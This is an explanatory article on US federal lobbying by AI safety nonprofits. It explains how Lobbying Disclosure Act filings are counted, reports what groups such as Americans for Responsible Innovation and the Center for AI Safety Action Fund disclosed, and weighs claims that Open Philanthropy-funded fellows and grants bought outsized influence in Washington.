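# Lobbying by AI safety groups in Washington: the disclosure record and the dispute over its influence

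## How federal lobbying is disclosed and counted

AI safety groups are nonprofits that lobby mainly for rules or public spending to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Several have registered to lobby the US federal government since late 2023, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation. People in Washington disagree about how much influence these groups have. Some say a few wealthy donors have bought outsized influence over AI policy, a view the news outlet Politico set out in its reporting in 2023 and 2024. Others say the groups are small compared with the industry they want Congress to regulate.

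Much of the argument is about dollar figures. The figures for lobbying itself come from quarterly reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan nonprofit, compiles those filings into searchable totals. These totals cover less than most readers would guess, and two people can use the same filings for one small group and reach figures more than $200,000 apart.

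### Who has to register

The LDA tests both whether a person counts as a lobbyist and how much money is involved. A person counts as a lobbyist if they are paid for the work, make more than one "lobbying contact", and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication with a covered official on a client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff, the political appointees who run the agencies, and senior military officers. Most career civil servants are not covered. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the official handbook for filers from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, gives these definitions but does not have the force of law.

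The financial threshold for registration depends on who employs the lobbyist. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register once its lobbying expenses exceed, or it expects them to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both amounts date from January 2025. The earlier thresholds of $14,000 and $3,000 applied to filings for 2024, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). A political-law consultant's training slides still list the $16,000 threshold (Gross, 2026). The next adjustment for inflation comes in 2029, according to the Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025).

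A group can do a fair amount of work on Capitol Hill without meeting both tests. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One lawyer talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but talks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the LDA, so the firm need not register for that client, however large the fee. A think tank whose experts each brief congressional staff occasionally could remain unregistered for the same reason. The lack of a registration is therefore poor evidence that an organisation has had no contact with Congress.

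### What a quarterly report contains

Registered organisations and firms report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. On the form, they list an amount of money, one or more codes for the general issue area, the specific issues and bills, the names of the active lobbyists, and the houses of Congress or agencies those lobbyists contacted. They do not have to state whether they were for or against a bill.

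The amount is a good-faith estimate. A filer with less than $5,000 to report ticks a box. Above that, the filer rounds to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. Rounding can shift a yearly total by up to $20,000 in either direction. This hardly matters for a large company but can matter a lot for a nonprofit with one lobbyist.

A lobbying firm reports the client's fee as income. An organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses, which include more than the lobbyists' salaries. If a chief executive who is not a lobbyist flies to Washington to see an official, the organisation must count the airfare, a share of the executive's pay, and the time of the research assistant who wrote the talking points. The Secretary and Clerk allow some latitude in how organisations calculate these expenses. An organisation may ask its staff to track their hours, or it may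 report the whole budget of its Washington office.

Organisations that report expenses also choose among three methods, which the form labels A, B and C.

| Method | Who may use it | Definition of lobbying | State lobbying and appeals to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | The LDA's own | Left out |
| B | Charities that report lobbying to the tax authority | The tax code's rules for charities | Included |
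| C | Businesses, trade associations and some other tax-exempt bodies | The tax code's rules on lobbying costs that businesses cannot deduct | Included |

A filer that chooses method B or C must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract state and public-facing lobbying. A company using method C and a nonprofit using method A therefore report somewhat different things under the same heading, and comparing them tends to make the company's federal lobbying look larger than it is. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, also warns users of its lobbying database that some organisations mistakenly include state lobbying or unrelated legal work in their reports.

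### What stays out of the figures

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, research and other background work count as lobbying only if the people doing the work intend, at the time, to use it in contacts with officials. A briefing note written for a meeting with a senator's office therefore counts, while a study written for publication does not, even if the senator's office later reads it.

Method A excludes most spending on public campaigns. In an example from the Secretary and Clerk, a corporation draws up a lobbying plan and pays for advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. It reports the cost of the plan but not the cost of the advertising space. Lobbying of state legislatures is also excluded, unless staff prepared the material for federal use as well. Grants to universities or think tanks, and fellowships that pay specialists' salaries in government offices, are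 not lobbying contacts, so they are not reported as lobbying even when the giver hopes they will shape policy.

The other large gap is donors' names. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's audit office, a registrant must name an outside organisation only if it gives more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. A foundation that gives a large sum but leaves the strategy to the recipient does not have to be named.

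Unreported lobbying is hard to measure. LaPira, a political scientist, estimated that interest groups of all kinds spent about $6.7 billion on lobbying the government in 2012, roughly twice the $3.3 billion they disclosed. That estimate is old and not specific to AI safety groups, but it is a reason to treat any total from the filings as a minimum.

### Charities and their action funds

Several AI safety groups pair a 501(c)(3) charity with an "action fund", a 501(c)(4) social welfare nonprofit, because US tax law treats the two differently. Donors can usually deduct gifts to the charity from their taxes, and in exchange it may lobby only within limits and may not take part in elections. Gifts to the action fund are not deductible as charitable donations, but it may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some election work. It need not publish its donors' names.

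Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* shows that the Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3). Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) formed in 2023. The fund registered as a lobbying organisation in September of that year.

Charities can lobby more than people often suppose. They may opt for a fixed formula that lets them spend on lobbying 20 percent of their first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million. Impala puts the Center for AI Safety's operating budget at $7.2 million for 2024. If all of that counted as charitable spending, the center could spend about $510,000 on state and federal lobbying combined, with no more than a quarter of it spent on urging the public to contact legislators. An action fund is not subject to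 either cap. It also keeps lobbying money in separate accounts, which helps a charity whose other funders don't want to be associated with lobbying.

### One report, line by line

On 17 October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) filed its lobbying report for the third quarter. The report gives expenses of $230,000 under method A and leaves the income line blank, as an organisation reporting on its own lobbying should.

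The filing names two in-house lobbyists, Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam. The form requires lobbyists to list government posts they held in the previous 20 years. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Thallam had been a senior counsellor at the White House budget office and chief economist of a Senate committee. Two salaries are unlikely to account for $230,000 in three months, so the amount probably includes other staff, overheads or outside help, but the form does not break down the total.

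The group used the issue codes for computer industry (CPI), science and technology (SCI), and budget and appropriations (BUD). The entries under the first two are identical and refer to "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The budget entry is more specific and refers to AI in the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce and Justice departments and related agencies. The lobbyists contacted the House and the Senate under all three codes, but no executive agency. The report does not divide the $230,000 among the codes. It lists no affiliated organisation, but this does not establish who paid, because a donor that took no part in the lobbying would not be listed.

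Other filers list many bills, but a long list is weak evidence of what a lobbyist worked on in a given quarter. Allegiance Strategies (2025), an outside firm, reported $30,000 of income for the third quarter of 2025 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity. Its report lists more than 20 bills, from the Kids Online Safety Act to the Chips Security Act. Most of them had lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, so the firm had probably carried the list over from older reports.

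### Finding AI in the filings

The LDA has no issue code for artificial intelligence. To find out who lobbies on it, OpenSecrets searched for the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such a search would find all three entries in the report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as an entry from a retailer that mentioned AI once among a dozen other concerns.

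Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reports that 158 organisations lobbied on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023, but that nobody knows exactly how much they spent on it. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, but those totals cover every issue they lobbied on. *Generative Influence*, a 2026 study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts individual lobbyists instead and includes data centres and autonomous vehicles in its search, so its figures cannot be combined with those of OpenSecrets in a single series.

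When Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*, asked on OpenSecrets' data forum how to measure lobbying spending by issue, OpenSecrets senior researcher Dan Auble replied that it cannot be done accurately. Most reports list several issues without showing how much was spent on each. A group's total lobbying spending is a fair estimate of its spending on AI if it lobbies on little else, but for a technology company the total is an upper bound, possibly far above the actual amount.

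### From filings to a yearly total

For any year since 2008, a yearly lobbying total is the sum of four quarterly reports. When an organisation has its own lobbyists and also hires outside firms, the same dollar can be reported twice, once in the organisation's expenses and once in the firm's income. OpenSecrets puts both kinds of amount in a single field, so adding up every row with such a client's name on it will overstate its spending.

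For example, two totals circulate for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbying spending in 2024: $270,000, which is attributed to OpenSecrets, and about $490,000, which adds the fees of two outside firms. Both come second-hand from an aggregator of lobbying data and are best read as approximate until they are checked against the quarterly reports.

Under the official rule, an organisation that files for itself must include all payments to outside firms in its expenses, whether or not those firms file their own reports. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a trade association that spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and $7,000 on an outside firm. Its total is $17,000, which puts it over the registration threshold. Auble likewise told Bach that self-filed expenses should already include the firms' fees, so adding the two counts the fees twice. The Center for Public Integrity,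 an investigative nonprofit, made the same correction when it estimated spending on climate lobbying.

Under that rule, the fund's total is $270,000. About $220,000 of it would be the two firms' fees, leaving about $50,000 for the fund's own staff and overheads. That is not much for a year, even for an organisation that had two employees in 2023. The fund may have left out some fees by mistake, and the filings cannot rule this out. If all three filers reported every quarter, the comparison rests on 12 rounded amounts, and rounding alone could in the worst case change the $50,000 by more than its full amount. Still, a filer's error should not be assumed without evidence. Even the higher total would be only about a fifth of the fund's 2024 expenses, which Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax returns, lists as $2.39 million.

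Legis1, another publisher of lobbying data, notes that totals for the same year also differ because filers amend their reports and publishers group affiliated organisations differently. For consistency, the totals in the following sections use an organisation's own reported expenses for any quarter in which it files a report, without adding outside firms' fees. If it files no report and only hires firms, the totals use the combined income those firms report from it.

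## What AI safety groups have reported since 2023

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the largest known spender among the AI safety groups that lobby the federal government. It spent between $1.8 million and $2.8 million on lobbying from early 2024 to the end of 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy each spent less than $300,000 in 2024. Several smaller groups have registered to lobby since 2023.

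No group has a complete and confirmed set of yearly totals. In the table, "filing" marks an amount taken directly from a quarterly report, and "unconfirmed" marks one taken from a second-hand source.

| Group | Legal form | First registration | Reported lobbying | Outside lobbyists | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | March 2024 | $230,000 in Q3 2024 (filing); $1.8 to $2.8 million for 2024 and 2025 together (unconfirmed) | Four firms | State AI laws, deepfakes, federal budget |
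| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | September 2023 | $270,000 in 2024 (unconfirmed) | Two firms | Defence and spending bills |
| Center for AI Policy | Nonprofit | Late 2023 | About $282,000 in 2024; about $152,000 in the first half of 2025 (unconfirmed) | One team, in 2023 | Catastrophic risks, labelling of AI content |
| American Security Fund | Nonprofit | September 2023 | $30,000 in Q3 2025; $30,000 in Q2 2026 (filings) | Allegiance Strategies | AI security, biosecurity, chip exports |
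| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) | 2023 | No confirmed amount | One team, 2023 to 2024 | AI policy in general |
| Control AI | Nonprofit | 2023 or 2024 | No confirmed amount | One team | Deepfakes and AI fraud |
| AI Policy Network | 501(c)(4) | April 2025 | No confirmed amount | None confirmed | Research money, AI testing, chip exports |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | Nonprofit | October 2025 | No confirmed amount | None confirmed | Chip exports, child safety, jobs |

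### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Eric Gastfriend is its executive director. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* dates the group to 2023 and describes its aim as building support in both parties for AI safety legislation, with a focus on catastrophic risks. Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three election committees. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

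The group's registration took effect on 11 March 2024. Legis1 puts the group's lobbying since April 2024 at $2.81 million. This probably covers all eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, because first-quarter reports were due in April and the figure appeared around the time the group added a new firm in early 2026. Legis1 also lists fees for three outside firms, which total $980,000: $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 for Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 for Navigators Global.

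It is unclear whether the $2.81 million adds those fees to the group's own expenses. If it does, the group's own reports total about $1.83 million, which would be the correct figure under the rule against counting fees twice. The one confirmed quarter fits this lower figure well, since eight quarters at $230,000 would total $1.84 million, but this is weak evidence because the group may have spent less at the start and more later. Longterm Wiki gives a third figure, $2.1 million, without a date.

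The lobbyists at the Kountoupes firm have worked for both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists former chiefs of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, then a Democrat, and to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican. It also lists a former legislative director for the Republican senator Todd Young and a former floor aide to the Senate Democratic whip. Lisa Kountoupes handled a president's relations with the House.

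The *Lobbying Registration* of the fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, shows that both of its lobbyists had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the AI legislation in Congress. Jonathan Hale had been Cantwell's general counsel, and Narda Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. Legis1 described the two as having no congressional experience and inferred that the group was relying on technical expertise instead of connections. Legis1 also dates the hiring to 9 January 2026, but the registration took effect on 19 November 2025.

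The best-documented funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Impala records $16.8 million from the Action Fund to the group. It also lists the group's revenue as $501,700 and its expenses as $23,100 for a filing year it labels 2024. The group reported spending ten times that amount on lobbying in a single quarter of 2024, so the revenue and expenses probably cover only its first months, and the $16.8 million probably includes grants from later years. The grant total has not been confirmed against the Action Fund's tax returns.

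If the $16.8 million figure is right, the highest estimate of the group's lobbying spending is a sixth of it. The rest may have paid for research, public campaigns and other work that federal lobbying reports leave out, or the group may not have spent it yet.

### Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco charity best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It set up the CAIS Action Fund that July, and the fund's lobbying registration took effect on 11 September. Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, leads the fund. According to its *Action Fund Team*, Krovi earlier played a key part in shaping federal guidelines for managing AI risks and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

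The fund's revenue rose from $718,870 in 2023 to $3,577,153 in 2024, and its expenses rose from $139,139 to $2,394,762, according to Cause IQ for 2023 and Siviq for 2024. The public summaries of its tax returns do not name its donors. The fund and its sister charity may share donors, but a gift to one is not evidence of a gift to the other.

Lobbying accounted for $270,000, or about 11 percent, of the fund's spending in 2024. Siviq's figures give some reason to wonder whether that total is too low. Siviq puts the top officer's pay at 8.2 percent of revenue, or about $293,000. The lobbying total leaves about $50,000 for in-house lobbying, roughly a sixth of that salary. That could still cover the lobbying time of a director who spends most of the year on management, fundraising and state policy, but it is a small amount for an organisation whose purpose is to influence legislation.

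In 2024 the fund sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defence and general funding bills, according to Longterm Wiki. Congress has to pass these bills in some form every year, so they can carry measures into law that might never get a vote of their own.

The fund also co-sponsored SB 1047 with two other advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. The California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This was perhaps the fund's best-known campaign, but a federal report under method A would leave out nearly all of its cost.

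### The short life of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy stated its purpose more openly than most groups, which describe their lobbying in neutral terms such as "artificial intelligence policy issues". ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists the center's purpose as supporting legislation "that mitigates catastrophic risks" from advanced, general-purpose AI. The only bill on that page is the AI Labeling Act of 2023, Senator Brian Schatz's proposal to make companies label AI-generated content.

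At first the center also hired outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists a team that included Cristina Antelo, who had worked for Senate Democrats, and Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. The team filed reports for the last two quarters of 2023 and then ended the relationship. After that the center relied on its own staff: Jason Green-Lowe; Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years; and Katherine Forscey, a former technology adviser to Representative Anna Eshoo.

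The center spent about $282,000 on lobbying in 2024. It spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, and $74,165 in the second. That is roughly $25,000 a month for a team of three.

The 2024 figure for the center is hard to reconcile with Legis1's total of $531,720 from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025. Subtracting the two quarters of 2025 leaves about $380,000 for 2024, nearly $100,000 more than the reported figure. Legis1 counted eight filings, but those 18 months should have produced only six quarterly reports. Most likely, the center corrected some reports and Legis1 counted both versions.

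The center ran out of money and ended most of its work around May 2025. It spent almost the same amount that quarter as in the quarter before, so it seems to have lobbied at nearly its usual level until near the end. Its closure shows that not all AI safety groups have had easy access to funding. The center's lobbying in 2024 was about as large as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's, but the fund took in over $1 million more than it spent that year.

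### Smaller and newer groups

The Future of Life Institute is older than the other groups and is best known for a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four outside lobbyists and reports from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. One of the four, Jordan Cooper, is a former special assistant to the Secretary of Transportation. The institute's registration gives only "artificial intelligence policy issues" as the subject, so it does not show whether the lobbyists raised a pause.

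Control AI, a campaign group that began in Britain, warns mainly about the danger of AI systems far more capable than people. Its early lobbying in Washington instead dealt with fake sexual images, the labelling of deepfakes, and the use of AI to copy a person's voice or likeness. These are the subjects of the three bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI*, all from the Congress of 2023 and 2024.

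The American Security Fund became a client of Allegiance Strategies on 12 September 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's registration took effect. Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported $30,000 from the American Security Fund for the second quarter of 2026, the same as for the third quarter of 2025. At that rate the client would pay $120,000 a year, but two quarters are not enough to show that the fee is steady. Between those two reports the firm added the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, to its long list of bills, and these additions are a better guide to its current work than the full list.

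The AI Policy Network, which describes its mission as preparing the US government for powerful AI systems, registered in April 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it had seven lobbyists, more than three times as many as Americans for Responsible Innovation listed for the third quarter of 2024. The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists two former Republican members of Congress, Chris Stewart of Utah and Drew Ferguson of Georgia (under his first name, Anderson). Ferguson was not listed the previous quarter. The others include former aides to the Democrats Nancy Pelosi, John Fetterman and Mikie Sherrill. The network's spending is the most important gap in the record, because a team of this size could cost as much as any other group in the table spends on lobbying.

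The Alliance for Secure AI Action registered in October 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) names three lobbyists: Brendan Steinhauser, its chief executive; Riki Parikh, who had worked for the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet and at the Department of Homeland Security; and Caleb Knapp, who lists no earlier government post.

This list is incomplete. Legis1 reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also lobbies on AI, but gives no amount.

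### What the groups asked for

The AI Policy Network's requests for public money are the most specific in these filings. In its budget entry for the second quarter of 2026, the group asks for funding for research on "AI alignment & AI control". Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and control research aims to prevent harm even when they don't. The group also asks Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and to "codify" it, meaning to establish it by law. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Unless it is established by law, a future administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

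The AI Policy Network listed the same requests in its report for the first quarter of 2026, but for the 2026 budget instead of the 2027 one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had lobbied on the Commerce Department's spending bill two years earlier, but it described the lobbying in its entry only as concerning AI.

Several groups also lobbied on exports of advanced chips. The AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI Action and the American Security Fund all list the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The AI Policy Network lists at least six other bills on chips or export controls, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to foreign customers who rent chips over the internet. The subject may come up so often partly because restricting chip exports appeals both to people who worry about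 AI in general and to people who worry mainly about China.

Other bills would put duties on AI developers or give outsiders more information about them. The AI Policy Network lists the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the government test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, and bills on independent audits, whistleblower protection and AI incident reporting. These come closest to the regulation that critics of the safety groups usually have in mind. The network also refers openly to "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses much milder language in its filings.

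Many of the remaining bills have little to do with extreme risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Alliance for Secure AI Action lists the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companion chatbots away from minors, and a bill that would make employers report job losses due to AI. The groups may lobby on present harms to win allies and get some regulation passed, or because they care about these harms as well.

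Outside evidence sometimes shows which side a group took on a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed H.R. 1, the large tax and spending bill of 2025. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision. Longterm Wiki credits the group with helping to organise a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws, signed by 260 state lawmakers (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). The group was therefore almost certainly lobbying against the provision.

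### The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's own lobbyists

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund also hires its own lobbyists. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026 from Kyle House Group, a Washington lobbying firm, each showing $110,000 from the fund. Both list the same four lobbyists: Porter DeLaney, Amy Porter Baldwin, Julian Fleischman and Kendyl Willox.

These two reports probably describe a single payment. A lobbying firm normally files one report per client each quarter, and it corrects a report by filing the whole form again. A corrected report would therefore repeat the client, the lobbyists and, unless the amount was the mistake, the payment. Two separate contracts with the same amount and the same lobbyists would be a strange coincidence. A tick in the form's amendment box would show that one report corrects the other. Until someone confirms this, $110,000 is the safer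 figure for the quarter, because $220,000 probably counts the same payment twice.

It is also unclear whether this lobbying concerned AI. According to Legis1, neither report gives a subject, and Legis1 bases the link to AI on the grantmaker's general interest in the field. Open Philanthropy has also given large sums to global health and farm animal welfare, both of which depend on decisions in Congress. The $110,000 therefore does not belong in a total for AI safety lobbying, but it shows that the largest known funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation has its own lobbying operation.

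## The case that philanthropic money bought outsized influence

Most of the money that worries critics of the AI safety movement goes to fellowships, think tanks and university research centres, so it never appears in a lobbying report. Between October 2023 and February 2024, Brendan Bordelon, a Politico reporter who covers the tech industry's influence in Washington, wrote a series of articles focused on this spending.

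The strongest version of the case is that few people in Congress or the federal agencies understand AI, so whoever supplies the experts can affect which problems officials take seriously and what goes into the first draft of a rule. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded many of those experts, and Moskovitz had also invested in an AI company that new rules would cover.

### The fellows

Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (13 October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find a one- or two-year post in Washington.

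Several of the fellows worked close to the centre of AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarises Bordelon's article, reports that each of the three had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had recently unveiled plans for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce. The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people they lend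 to the government.

The funder's records broadly support this account. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of 15 fellows and lists each fellow's host. Max Katz went to Heinrich's office and Julia Pan to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three others went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and similar nonprofits. Some specialized in biosecurity, so not all of the money went to AI work.

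Open Philanthropy advertised the programme publicly in 2021, so it is hard to agree with Lazzaro that the influence was covert. But the advertisement also supports Bordelon's view that these were not minor jobs. Congressional fellows could expect to draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions, and Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly.

The programme has grown since. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, counts more than 50 placements and reports that everyone who finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. A donor who pays for one year may therefore affect who works in government for much longer. Horizon is still recruiting for posts that start by August 2027, according to a Rutgers notice.

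These sources establish the placements and the payments, but they do not show that any senator acted differently as a result. The claim that the network "took over" Washington is therefore an inference. Congressional offices choose their fellows and compete for them. Open Philanthropy noted that fellows in a similar programme, TechCongress, received seven offers each in 2020. Founders Pledge points out that even Senator Ted Cruz, who later investigated such arrangements, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. An office that gets an expert for free may do what it already intended to do, but faster and better.

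A later case shows how hard it is to connect a fellow to a bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not answer when a reporter asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The fellow may have helped shape it, but Banks may also have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips.

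### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December 2023 Bordelon reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works mainly for the federal government, had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. They had worked mostly on section 4, which required developers of powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Cruz repeated these findings in a September 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, RAND said at the time that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

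Bordelon put Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND in 2023 at more than $15 million. The exact sum was $16 million, with $5.5 million given in April and $10.5 million in October. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the October grant. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all four grants as he chose, and he put much of the money into policy training and research on emerging technology.

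These gifts could support only a small part of RAND. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, about 71 percent of it from US federal agencies. The 2023 gifts, worth $16 million, would be about 3 percent of the 2025 revenue. Still, that amount can transform one research programme inside a large institution, and AI policy was a young field.

The RAND article contains the best evidence of influence in the series, because it connects particular people to a text that took effect. Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner. But this does not prove that the donor bought the result. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist most closely involved, had both worked at the White House before joining RAND, so they did not need Open Philanthropy to introduce them.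 Alstott had also made his six recommendations openly, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Cruz found all of them in the order.

Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helps fund, complained that Bordelon had written with "a conspiratorial tone" about ordinary work. Nevo said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo added that the order's provisions on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, repeated promises companies had already made to the White House. The reply is persuasive about RAND's methods but does not address whether one donor should pay for so much of the advice on one subject.

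### From culture clash to registered lobbyists

Bordelon's *When Silicon Valley's AI Warriors Came to Washington*, published on 30 December 2023, describes the culture clash between effective altruists and the capital's existing technology-policy community. The clash is stronger evidence that the effective altruists had become visible than that they had become powerful, since people who had already taken over would probably meet less resistance.

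On 23 February 2024, Bordelon reported that two nonprofits with billionaire backing, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were now lobbying directly. Schonauer (2024), in a short notice of the article in *Trending*, wrote that many critics saw the effort as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The two groups had registered to lobby several months before Bordelon's report.

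Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) showed that much of the network did not appear in the lobbying filings. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance, said it had met two dozen lawmakers before it expanded into formal lobbying. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million in total on risks from advanced AI.

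Americans for Responsible Innovation is a weaker example, because the Open Philanthropy Action Fund seems to have expanded a project that already existed. Co-founder Eric Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for the whole project himself. He had also helped start an effective altruism group at Harvard, so he shared the movement's concerns before the fund gave his organization any money.

### Conflict of interest

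The financial and personal ties to AI companies are well documented. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Matheny served on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, although Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake, according to VentureBeat.

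Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. That description is too broad, because the money came from a foundation and most of the first fellows did not go to Congress. But his objection doesn't depend on it. A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to favour a particular outcome, whether or not they act on it.

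Horizon answers that it is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and does not screen applicants for ideology. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that Horizon ran independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. He also said that former employees of AI companies can be among those companies' sharpest critics. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

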